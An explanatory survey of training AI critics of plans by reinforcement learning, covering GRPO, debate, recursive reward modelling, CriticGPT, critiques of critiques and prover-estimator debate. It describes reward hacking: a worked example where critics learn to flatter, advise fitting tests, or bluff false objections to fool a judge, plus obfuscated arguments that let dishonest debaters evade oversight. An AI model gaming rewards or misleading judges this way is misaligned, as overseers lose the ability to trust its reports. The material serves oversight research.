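# Training an AI critic of plans by the outcome of its critique

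## What it means to pay a critic by results

A language model that has to repair a program, answer a research question or book a flight usually commits early to a plan, and that plan can be wrong. One remedy is to have a second language model read the plan and write a critique. Prompting is enough to set this up, but researchers increasingly train the critic by reinforcement learning, which scores the text it writes with a number called the reward and makes high-reward text more likely. Paying a critic by results means basing the reward on what happens after someone has read the critique, such as whether the revised plan scores better, the task succeeds, or a judge rejects the plan.

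Rewarding a critic by results is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good critique looks like. The obvious alternative is to train on critiques collected from people or from a stronger AI system, which *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes as expensive and hard to scale. Another is to label each step of a plan as right or wrong, but *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) points out that a step that looks wasted may be exploration that later steps depend on. Rewarding results avoids both problems, but training then favours any text that raises the reward, even if it isn't helpful criticism. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns more reward without doing the intended task any better.

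### Who reads the critique

Papers use different names for the two models. The planner produces the work to be critiqued, which may be an ordinary plan, a mathematical solution or a draft essay. Papers also call it the actor, the generator, the proposer or "Alice". The critic, also called the advisor or "Bob", writes the critique. Some designs add a judge, either a person or a third model, whose verdict on the plan becomes the reward.

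The most important choice in a design is where the critique goes. In a revision design, it goes back to the planner. In the simplest version, used by Xi and colleagues, the planner answers a question, the critic comments on the answer, and the planner reads the comment and writes a second answer. Polezhaev and colleagues have the critic step in partway through a longer task. The critic reads everything the planner has done so far and adds an analysis with advice, and the planner then continues the task.

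In a debate design, the critique goes to the judge, who assesses the plan as written. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. The planner solves a mathematics problem and the critic writes a short critique. The judge, a weaker model that stays fixed during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the planner's final answer is correct. The planner's reward is r, its share of the votes, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the planner, the planner gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

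These two channels do quite different things for the plan. A revision can rescue a bad plan on the spot, and it can also wreck a good one if the planner follows bad advice. A critique in a two-turn debate cannot improve the plan it attacks at all. Its benefit, if there is one, arrives later and indirectly, because a planner that keeps losing votes to good objections learns to write plans that survive them. (Recursive reward modelling, a proposal in which trained assistants help a person evaluate another model's work, also addresses the critique to the supervisor.)

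The weaker judge stands in for a human who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than any human at the task. Research on this problem, called scalable oversight, develops methods for supervising AI work that the supervisor could not judge unaided.

### How a score changes the critic

Most of the recent work uses some form of group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to train a model on mathematics problems. For a critic it works as follows. Take one plan and have the critic write several different critiques of it, say G of them. Follow each one through to its consequence and record the reward, r₁ to r_G. Then compute for each critique

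$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. This number, the advantage, is positive for critiques that did better than the group average and negative for the rest. The training step makes the first sort more likely and the second sort less likely, in proportion to the size of A, with a cap on how far a single update can move the model. Every word of a critique receives the same advantage. Nothing in the formula identifies which sentence did the good or the harm.

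Older methods compared each reward with a forecast from a second neural network, often as large as the model being trained. Reinforcement learning researchers have long called that network "the critic" too, though it outputs only numbers, not written criticism. GRPO drops it and uses the group average as the forecast. It seems to lose little by doing so. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proves that in the limit of large samples GRPO is equivalent to a method with access to the true expected reward at every stage of training. The paper also calls GRPO a cornerstone of how developers now train models to reason.

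A critic can be rewarded for the revised plan's score or for its improvement over the original. Xi and colleagues define both rewards, one as the correctness of the second answer and the other as the difference in correctness between the two answers. Under the formula, both give the same advantages if every critique in the group addresses the same original plan, because subtracting that plan's score lowers each reward and the group's mean by the same amount.

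The choice matters only when the no-critique result *replaces* the group mean. Polezhaev and colleagues tried this by letting the planner continue several times without advice, averaging its success, and crediting each critique with its margin over that average. Under this rule, a critique that lowers the planner's success gets a negative advantage even if the other critiques lowered it more, which seems right. Later in training, though, nearly every critique is better than none, so mediocre ones get positive advantages too. Their run with this rule improved early and later fell behind the simpler version. They measured it on only 20 tasks, without error bars, and rightly decline to rank the two.

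### What the reward can measure

The reward r in the formula can come from almost anywhere. Four sources cover most designs.

The reward can measure the critique itself, regardless of what follows. In one version, the critic states whether the plan is right or wrong and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the known correct answer. Xi and colleagues call this a direct reward, as opposed to an indirect reward, which depends on the revision. In a looser version, a judge model reads the critique and rates how valid, specific and actionable it looks. There is good reason to distrust such ratings, because a critique can be correct and well written and still not help the model that has to act on it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. On a thousand writing tasks, they kept the draft and the planner fixed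 and replaced a smaller critic with a larger one. The ratings of the critiques went up, but the revised drafts hardly improved. When they instead kept the critique fixed and used a larger planner for the revision, the drafts improved a good deal.

Approval reward measures how much the reader of the critique likes or accepts it. It is easy to collect and available for every task, including those where no one can check the answer. It also comes before anyone knows whether the advice worked.

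Outcome reward measures how well the plan does after the critique. Sometimes this is actual success, but more often it is a proxy, such as the share of automatic tests that a program passes. Kim and colleagues stress that outcome reward also has an attribution problem. A capable planner may improve its draft on a second pass regardless of the critique, and the critic is rewarded anyway. Comparing several critiques of the same draft removes part of this problem, since they all benefit equally from the second pass.

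Verdict reward, finally, comes from the judge's decision on the plan. In a debate it is usually the opposite of what the planner gets.

### One plan, four critiques

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these rules can pull. A planner proposes a repair to a shop's payment program. As it stands the repair has a 40% chance of working in real use and scores 0.50 on the shop's automatic tests. The critic produces four critiques:

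1. "This breaks on any order that mixes two currencies. You have missed the main problem." The claim is true, and the tone is blunt.
2. "Excellent plan. You might give the function a clearer name."
3. "Look up the values that the tests expect and return those."
4. "THIS REPAIR DELETES CUSTOMER RECORDS." It does no such thing.

| Critique | Chance of real success if the planner revises | Test score after revision | Planner's rating of the critique | Chance that a judge rejects the plan |
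|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real flaw, bluntly put | 70% | 0.70 | 5/10 | 0.6 |
| 2. Praise and a cosmetic change | 40% | 0.52 | 9/10 | 0.1 |
| 3. Advice on fitting the test | 30% | 0.95 | 7/10 | 0.3 |
| 4. Emphatic false objection | 35% | 0.45 | 4/10 | 0.8 |

Critique 2 earns the highest reward when the reward is approval, critique 3 when it is the test score, and critique 4 when it is the judge's verdict. Critique 1 earns the highest reward only when the reward is real success. The three wrong choices require no malice in the critic and no fault in the training algorithm, because each one maximizes the reward used in training.

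Running the same numbers through the GRPO formula gives the direction in which a single training step would push each critique:

| Critique | Paid by approval | Paid by test score | Paid by verdict | Paid by real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.65 | +0.23 | +0.56 | +1.69 |
| 2 | +1.43 | −0.70 | −1.30 | −0.24 |
| 3 | +0.39 | +1.53 | −0.56 | −0.88 |
| 4 | −1.17 | −1.06 | +1.30 | −0.56 |

When the reward is approval, training discourages the honest critique (critique 1) from the first step. When the reward is the test score or the verdict, critique 1 starts with a positive advantage, so the critic at first gets better both at finding real flaws and at the trick. As the trick becomes common, the group average rises. Once the average test score passes 0.70, or the average chance of rejection passes 0.6, critique 1 falls below average and training starts to remove it. Checking such a run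 only early on could easily give false reassurance.

A judge who rejects this plan because of Critique 4 will be right 60% of the time, since that is how often the plan fails. But the objection has no connection to the plan's actual weakness. If the judge cannot check the objection, it will work about as well against a sound plan, where an honest critic would have nothing to say. An objection to a sound plan that the critic makes because it is rewarded for doing so is a spurious critique, and winning by persuading the judge of something false is judge hacking.

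The last column of the table makes real success look a little more reliable as a reward than it is, because a training run observes only whether each task worked, not a 70% success rate. With one trial each, critique 1 would fail while critique 4 succeeded about one time in ten (0.30 × 0.35), and the update would then favor the worse critique. In another 11% of groups, all four trials would end alike, leaving no difference in reward to learn from. Polezhaev and colleagues discard such groups and draw new ones. To handle the noise, they sample sixteen critiques from each state and run one continuation for each; running five gave smoother curves and about the same final performance. Noise therefore makes training on real outcomes slower and more compute-intensive, but doesn't bias it in any particular direction. If the reward measures the wrong thing, more samples only help the critic learn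 to exploit it sooner.

Real success is clearly the best of the four things to reward, but it is often unavailable. Kenton and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, which use mathematics problems with known answers only so that they can check what training has done. Where such answers exist, one would train on them directly and not need a judge. Debate was originally proposed for the hard cases: long research reports, plans whose effects take years to show, and work that no available person is competent to check.

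### The debate proposal of 2018

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts by ranking tasks by how hard they are for people to do or judge. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. With still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second system could point out the flaws, but the person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so someone has to be able to answer the objection, then someone has to be able to answer that reply, and so on.

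Their game cuts this regress short. Two AI systems see a question or a proposed action, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge reads the exchange and decides which system said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, meaning one side wins what the other loses, and both systems train by playing against copies of themselves. After training, the debate can stop at the opening answers, because its purpose was to train the systems that give them.

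Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge follows only the line of argument that both players consider decisive, without surveying everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali. Similarly, a novice who cannot evaluate a professional's Go move can watch two professionals play the position out and count the score at the end.

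All of this depends on their central claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They treat the claim as an empirical one that may be true in some settings and not in others.

The theoretical support comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a fast algorithm H that can only answer yes or no. One model that tries to convince H can settle questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) says yes?", the class known as NP. Adding a critic changes the form to

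$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, there is a plan x that the judge accepts whatever critique y comes back. This game between planner and critic covers a larger class of questions than a judge and a lone planner are thought to handle. If the number of rounds grows in step with the size of the question, the game covers PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any board game of limited length. The result assumes that the players always find the best move, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy.

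"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Two players, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit, took turns revealing the pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with pixels from the debate. That is a large gain, but the players found their moves by search instead of training. The rules also made it impossible to lie about a pixel, whereas critics that write prose can make false claims.

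Later work found a gap in the central claim. A dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate, so the honest debater knows that something is wrong but cannot say where. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how such "obfuscated arguments" let a dishonest debater force a draw under the classic rules. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a repair in which one side, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities. An honest prover can always win under this protocol if it can find a breakdown into solvable parts that also meets a technical stability condition. If no such breakdown exists, the protocol rejects the argument, even if it is correct.

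The change that matters most for trained critics is that they can't choose which side to argue. In Irving and colleagues' game, both players choose what to argue, and the second can give the same answer as the first if that answer is correct. Irving and colleagues count it as a strength that "no one is forced to lie", and this freedom was part of their reply to the worry that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. A reward of 1 − r fixes the critic's side before it has read the plan, so when the plan is sound, all of the critic's reward has to come from a judge's mistake.

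Irving and colleagues also noticed that a losing player has reason to gamble, in debate as in Go, and that a debater can gamble by misleading the judge. A critic reviewing a sound plan is in the same position as the losing player. Under the eight-vote rule, it earns nothing if it admits that the plan is fine and the judge agrees, but it earns 0.25 if it bluffs and fools the judge in two of the eight votes.

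## Critics that help a human supervisor

A reward of 1 − r gives the critic an incentive to bluff whenever the plan is sound. One way to remove that incentive is to stop setting the critic against the planner. The critic instead helps the person who has to judge the plan, and that person rates how useful the help was. Recursive reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is based on this idea.

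### Recursive reward modelling

Ordinary reward modelling works like this. A person rates a model's outputs, a second network called the reward model learns to predict the ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to score well on the predictions. The person doesn't need to know how to do the task, but does need to recognise a good result. For the design of a corporate network, or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, people often can't, because the result is too complex or takes too long to appear. The recursion approaches such tasks in steps:

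1. Train a model A₁ by reward modelling on a task that people can judge unaided. The task is itself a piece of evaluation, such as summarising the plot of a novel.
2. Train a model A₂ on a harder task, such as writing the novel. A person still supplies the ratings, but reads A₁'s summary instead of the whole book.
3. Let trained models like these help people rate the work of A₃, and so on.

Leike and colleagues use a critic as one of the helpers in dividing up the evaluation of a novel. If the person evaluating the novel forgets to assess some aspect of it, training may push that aspect in any direction. So one model proposes a list of things to check, and a second criticises the list by naming what it leaves out.

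The critic's pay differs from debate in one respect. The person makes two judgements, rating the critique to train the critic and then rating the plan with the critique's help to train the planner. A critic that reports "I found nothing wrong" can therefore earn full reward if the person agrees. The price is that nobody has an incentive to expose a false critique. The person has to notice it unaided, and a critic that merely sounds helpful gets paid too. In the terms used earlier, this is close to approval reward. (The two proposals can also be combined, since Leike and colleagues allow the models to be copies of one model playing an adversarial game.)

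The approach depends on evaluation being easier than production at every step. Even if it is, A₁'s mistakes could cause larger mistakes in A₂. Leike and colleagues list this as an open question and hope that models trained to look for such errors can reduce them.

### Knowing that an answer is bad and saying why

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a language model to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. They trained it to imitate critiques that people had written, and used no reinforcement learning.

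They then asked paid reviewers to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. Reviewers with critiques found about 50% more. To test whether reviewers were simply accepting whatever the model suggested, the experiment included summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers of those summaries also judged the reviewers' other objections, and considered about the same share valid whether the reviewers had critiques (71%) or not (73%). This is decent evidence that the critiques helped, though most of the extra flaws were minor.

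The more lasting contribution is a way to measure whether a model can detect a bad answer without being able to explain what is wrong with it. The test compares two methods of choosing between answers to the same question. In the first, the model chooses using its own yes-or-no estimate of whether each answer contains a flaw. In the second, the model writes a critique of each answer, and a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, then chooses the answer that fares better on those judgments. If the first method picks better answers, the model has information that its critiques do not convey.

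On the summaries, the first method picked better answers, by about as much for large models as for small ones. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap on logic puzzles but the reverse on addition and reading-comprehension questions, so the result depends on the task. They also suggest that part of the gap might arise because a model recognises the style of a careless writer and marks the answer down without having noticed any particular mistake.

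A gap of this kind is encouraging for anyone who wants to train critics with rewards, because rewards could draw out ability the model already has. Imitation can do little to close the gap. Saunders and colleagues note that their model was unlikely to write a critique that none of its human teachers would have written.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues added reinforcement learning in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer and commented on passages of the code.

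The difficulty was getting ratings worth training on. Someone who doesn't know what is wrong with a program can't easily tell a good critique from a confident one. So the researchers paid contractors to plant bugs:

1. A contractor edits a working-looking answer to insert a subtle bug, and writes a description of the bug as if reporting it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing AI critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
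3. The contractor compares several critiques of the altered code without knowing which model wrote which. The ratings cover whether a critique found the planted bug, whether it invented problems, and how good it was overall.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic against it.

The reward is still a person's rating of the critique and doesn't depend on whether anyone later fixed the program. But the rater knows of at least one planted bug that a good critique has to mention. Knowing this seems to matter a great deal. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, probably because raters agreed less often about which critique was better.

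On planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimate that getting the same gain from a larger model, instead of from reinforcement learning, would have taken about thirty times the computing power in initial training. They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the example and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the critic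 had selected suspicious examples for the first one, but that selection is useful in itself.

The published results for naturally occurring bugs are inconsistent. In both the paper's abstract and OpenAI's announcement, raters preferred the model's critiques in 63% of cases, but the comparison is with human critiques in the abstract and with ChatGPT's critiques in the announcement.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, and it padded its critiques with nitpicks. It did so less than ChatGPT but much more than people. The two problems are hard to separate from its success, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more. McAleese and colleagues turned this into an adjustable setting. They sampled 28 critiques per program and chose the one with the highest value of

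$$\text{reward model score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}$$

A larger λ makes the critique more thorough but produces more false alarms. The researchers do not know which setting would be best for training a planner. A person editing CriticGPT's draft did better than CriticGPT alone at any setting, inventing fewer problems while being similarly thorough.

The training data may have contributed to the false alarms. Most of the programs contained a planted bug, so the critic seldom saw code with nothing wrong with it. The experiment also didn't test whether training a planner on the assisted ratings would improve its code, which is the goal of recursive reward modelling, because that was too expensive. McAleese and colleagues assume it would, but warn that a critic could introduce its own consistent biases into the ratings.

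### From experiment to code review

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a product that continued this work, an automated reviewer for code that AI systems write faster than people can read it. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz, who had also worked on CriticGPT, reported that the reviewer checks every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. It works much better when it has access to the whole code base instead of only the changed lines.

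ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, reports that the developers trained the reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, even though it would miss more bugs, because programmers stop reading a tool that raises too many. This was the opposite of the choice made for CriticGPT. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That is a better sign of usefulness than a thumbs-up, because acting on a comment takes effort, but people also act on comments that are wrong. Trębacz names over-reliance by developers and models learning to game the check as new risks. The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model, so they are likely to miss the same problems.

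### Critiques of critiques

If a trained critic's main defect is that it invents flaws, a natural response is to have something check whether the flaws are real. Saunders and colleagues had suggested "critiquers of critiquers" as a next step, and in 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek built them into training.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic to read mathematical proofs, list the problems, and give a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had supplied the true scores s. The first version of the reward was

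$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0 because it omits a case. A critic that gives it 0 but cites a division by zero that isn't in the proof still earns the full reward of 1, because the reward depends only on the score. So the researchers had experts grade a set of critiques, trained a second model to predict those grades, and multiplied the critic's reward by the predicted grade, R_meta. A critique that cites the nonexistent division by zero now earns about 0, while one that identifies the missing case earns about 1.

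The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The second model graded this quality and had also been part of the reward during training, so some of the rise could just mean that the critic had learned to get high grades from that model. Better evidence comes from a planner that Shao and colleagues trained to write proofs, using the critic's scores. Human experts judged that its proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

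They also used critiques of critiques to replace most of the human labour. The critic writes many independent critiques of each new proof. Each reported flaw is then checked several times, and it counts as real if most of the checks confirm it. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score as its label. If no flaw is confirmed, it gets a 1. Doubtful cases go to an expert or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

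Related designs soon appeared. *ScalePRM* (2025) has a model criticise a step-by-step check of a mathematical solution and then merge the two into a corrected check. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses only a small set of human critiques to train a "MetaCritic", which lists the points that a critique of a given answer should cover and scores critiques against that list.

This helps a human supervisor only if a critique of a critique is easier to judge than the critique itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested that in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), with 32 people and five sets of 64 exam questions. Some people answered the questions, others read two answers and gave their own verdict, and others read two answers plus two such verdicts. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% in the first role to 83% in the second and 91% in the third.

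Those numbers overstate the method's advantage, because the later readers benefit from several people's work. Wen and colleagues therefore also report majority votes at equal effort, where the average advantage of critiques of critiques over a vote among ordinary critiques falls to only 1.6 percentage points. The gain is 4.0 points on mathematics, 2.6 on visual puzzles, 1.0 on civil-service questions, 0.2 on English and zero on Chinese.

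When people judged chains of critiques written by AI models, they were usually more accurate than the models had been at the previous level, but a third level of critique lowered human accuracy in three of four comparisons. AI models reading such chains mostly adopted the majority answer. When shown two wrong answers, one model gave the right answer 1.1% of the time. But nobody had trained these models as critics, so the results are weak evidence about a system like DeepSeek's.

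### A weak critic for a stronger planner

So far the critic has been at least as capable as the person it helps. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers the reverse case, where the critic is weaker than the planner it helps. A supervisor who can't solve the problem or judge the answer might still say something useful, such as "check the boundary case", and leave the rest to the planner.

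Their main test pairs a 14-billion-parameter planner with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. The planner answers, the critic comments, and the planner revises. They repeat this up to sixteen times per question and count the question as solved if any revised answer is right. To test how much the critique's content matters, they also apply a single critique to all sixteen answers. They choose it at random, or choose one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one ("best") or a right answer into a wrong one ("worst").

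| Questions solved within sixteen tries | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, no revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A fresh critique for each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One best critique for all | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One random critique for all | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One worst critique for all | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, the quality of the critique clearly matters, and the planner does no better with the worst critique than with none. On instruction-following, the worst critique still produces more than three quarters of the gain. Most of that improvement probably comes from a second attempt at the answer. Testing a planner that revises without any critique would settle this, but the experiment didn't include that condition.

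There are two more reasons for caution. First, the science test is multiple-choice, so anything that makes the planner vary its answers raises the chance that one of sixteen is right. With a single try, the critique adds only 1.5 points. Second, the scores are noisy. A single try has only one critique to choose from, so the "best", "random" and "worst" scores should be the same, but on instruction-following they range from 68.3% to 73.8%.

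Jin and colleagues then train the planner, but not the critic, so that the planner answers as it would have after reading a helpful critique. Average accuracy over eight sampled answers rises from 61.6% to 68.7% on instruction-following. On a set of science questions, it rises from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then falls to 39.3% by the end of training. However, the method decides which critiques are helpful by checking whether the revised answer is correct, and a supervisor who already has the correct answers needs a weak critic much less than one who doesn't.

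### When nobody can find the flaw

A supervisor without an answer key needs the critic to point to the mistake, but even a capable critic may be unable to do so when it knows the plan is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found this problem when they had people debate physics questions in front of judges with less expertise, repeatedly narrowing the dispute to a smaller claim. Dishonest debaters learned to build obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can locate.

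Their simplest recipe for defending a false claim F is to pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of the two is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Defending each of these claims in the same way gives four claims, and after ten rounds there are 1,024, of which exactly one is false.

A critic rewarded for naming the false claim will guess correctly about once in a thousand attempts. Rewarding a general warning that there must be a mistake somewhere could also reward a dishonest critic, who can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. The judge can hardly tell these cases apart, because in both of them every step that anyone checks turns out to be fine.

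This is the gap that Saunders and colleagues measured, in a form that better training may not close. For example, a quick test can show that a 617-digit number is composite. Suppose a planner claims that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above it. The critic knows that at least one claim is false, but to tell which, it would have to make progress on factoring the number, which is beyond any known method. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. They were more worried by the physics arguments, which looked like honest ones. They could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, though they give examples rather than a measured success rate.

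They conclude that debate can support two kinds of argument: those short enough for a search to find a single flaw, and those robust enough that only many flaws could overturn the conclusion. They doubt that either kind exists for most important decisions.

### Paying the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, builds on the robust kind. The planner now has to show that the critic's probabilities are wrong, instead of the critic having to find the flaw.

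1. The planner answers the question, and the critic gives a probability for it.
2. The planner breaks the claim under discussion into a few smaller claims. It also declares whether the critic's probability for the larger claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. The critic assigns probabilities to the smaller claims.
4. The planner earns a reward if these new numbers contradict the old one in the direction it declared. The critic loses the same amount.
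5. The planner picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats. In the final round, a human judgement takes the place of the critic's numbers.

The planner's reward in each round is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a_k\, (m_k - p_k)$$

where p_k is the critic's earlier probability, and a_k is +1, −1 or 0 for "too low", "too high" or "about right". The value m_k is 1 if the larger claim holds when one draws the truth of the smaller claims from the critic's new probabilities, and 0 if it doesn't. The rounds count down to k = 0, so with ρ above 1 the stakes rise towards the end.

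In an obfuscated argument with ten steps, one of them false, the critic can say that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 90% likely to be true. These numbers are consistent, so the planner gains nothing from comparing them. If the planner picks a step to pursue, that step is probably true and the critic is off by only 0.1. If the planner obfuscates again one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. A critic that bluffs against a sound argument does worse. It can keep its probabilities low for a while, but a human makes the final judgement, when the stakes are highest, and an honest planner then wins back more than it lost earlier.

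Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests until the program as a whole is convincing.

They prove that an honest planner with a stable, solvable breakdown has a positive expected reward against any critic, however powerful. They also prove that for any planner, honest or not, some critic can hold the planner's average reward close to a ceiling proportional to how often its answers are right, using not too much more computation than the planner. This second result does not require the breakdown to be stable.

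Stability means that small doubts about the steps produce only small doubts about the conclusion. If each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ = 4. In a proof that needs all 1,000 of its steps to hold, ρ is 1,000. The protocol can't distinguish such a proof from an obfuscated one, so it tends to reject both.

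The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

The guarantees are also weak in practice. The honest planner's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument subdivides. For the drug example with d = 3, that is 1/256, while the reward in the last round alone can range from −1 to 1. A training run would have to detect that small advantage amid a lot of noise. The bound on the critic's computation grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. For q = 2 that factor is 64, and for q = 10 it is about a billion.

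## Critics paid when the revised answer is better

CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of its critiques. If the planner can revise its answer and something can score the revision, that score can serve as the critic's reward, so nobody has to rate the critique. Most work on this approach uses mathematics and programming problems because a computer can easily check the answers.

### One training step

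For a programming problem, a single step of training might go as follows:

1. The planner writes a program, which happens to be wrong.
2. The critic reads the problem and the program and writes eight different critiques.
3. The same planner gets its program back eight times, each time with a different critique, and writes eight revised programs.
4. A computer runs each revision on the problem's tests. A revision that passes all of them scores 1, and any other scores 0.
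5. Suppose two revisions pass. The average score is 0.25, and the GRPO formula gives an advantage of +1.73 to each of the two critiques that led to a working program and −0.58 to each of the other six. The update changes the critic accordingly and leaves the planner as it was.

An early version of the idea, *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), predates GRPO. It trained a critic to improve the output of GPT-3, a model over 200 times larger that the researchers could query but not retrain. One task was planning household chores. A plan for putting soap in a dishwasher might omit the step of opening the soap dispenser, and a good critique would point that out. The critic first learned to imitate critiques written by people. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for the word overlap between GPT-3's revised plan and a reference plan.

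The trained critic brought the overlap to 22.1 on a scale of 100. A critic that only imitated people reached 19.4, and the bare instruction "Improve the answer" reached 15.8. With human critiques GPT-3 reached 40.7, so there was plenty of room left. (Word overlap is also a crude measure of a plan, since two good plans can use different words.)

The method helped less on a second task, sorting words alphabetically. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly on its own. The critic trained by imitation had learned from artificial mistakes unlike GPT-3's own, and its advice lowered the figure to 38.9%. Training the critic on outcomes with reinforcement learning raised it to 66.1%, but most of that gain only made up for the loss from imitation. The instruction "Improve the answer" did almost as well, at 65.9%.

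### Programs that pass their tests

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to 18,820 competition programming problems. In their method, CTRL, the planner and the critic start as the same 32-billion-parameter model, and training changes only the critic.

Few critiques from an untrained model lead to a working program, so the researchers first showed the model the test results, had it write critiques using them, and trained the critic to produce the same critiques without seeing the results. They then trained the critic by reinforcement learning with GRPO. An older algorithm, which uses a second network to predict rewards, was unstable here because those predictions were too noisy.

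The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. All figures are percentages of all the problems.

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After imitation | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same, five rounds of critique | 16.24 | 9.21 | 0.85 |

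The figures in the last column look small because few programs were right to begin with. The critic trained by imitation broke 38% of the programs that already worked (3.03 out of 7.88). Reinforcement learning cut this to 11%. About two thirds of the 3.4 points it added to the pass rate came from breaking fewer working programs, and the rest came from fixing more broken ones.

Spoiling matters more when the planner revises repeatedly. Xie and colleagues describe a critic by two numbers: p_cc, the chance that a right answer stays right after a revision, and p_cw, the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If both stay constant, the share of right answers settles where as many are being spoiled as fixed, at

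$$\frac{p_{cw}}{1-p_{cc}+p_{cw}}$$

This is one third for the weak critic in the simulation (0.7 and 0.15) and three quarters for the strong one (0.9 and 0.3). The real critic trained only on single revisions, but its pass rate kept rising over five rounds. Without training, the same model reached only 9.21% after five rounds.

The trained critic can't run the programs it reads, but its 11.76% equals the result of an untrained critic that could see the test results. This is probably the best evidence that it learned something about finding bugs from training.

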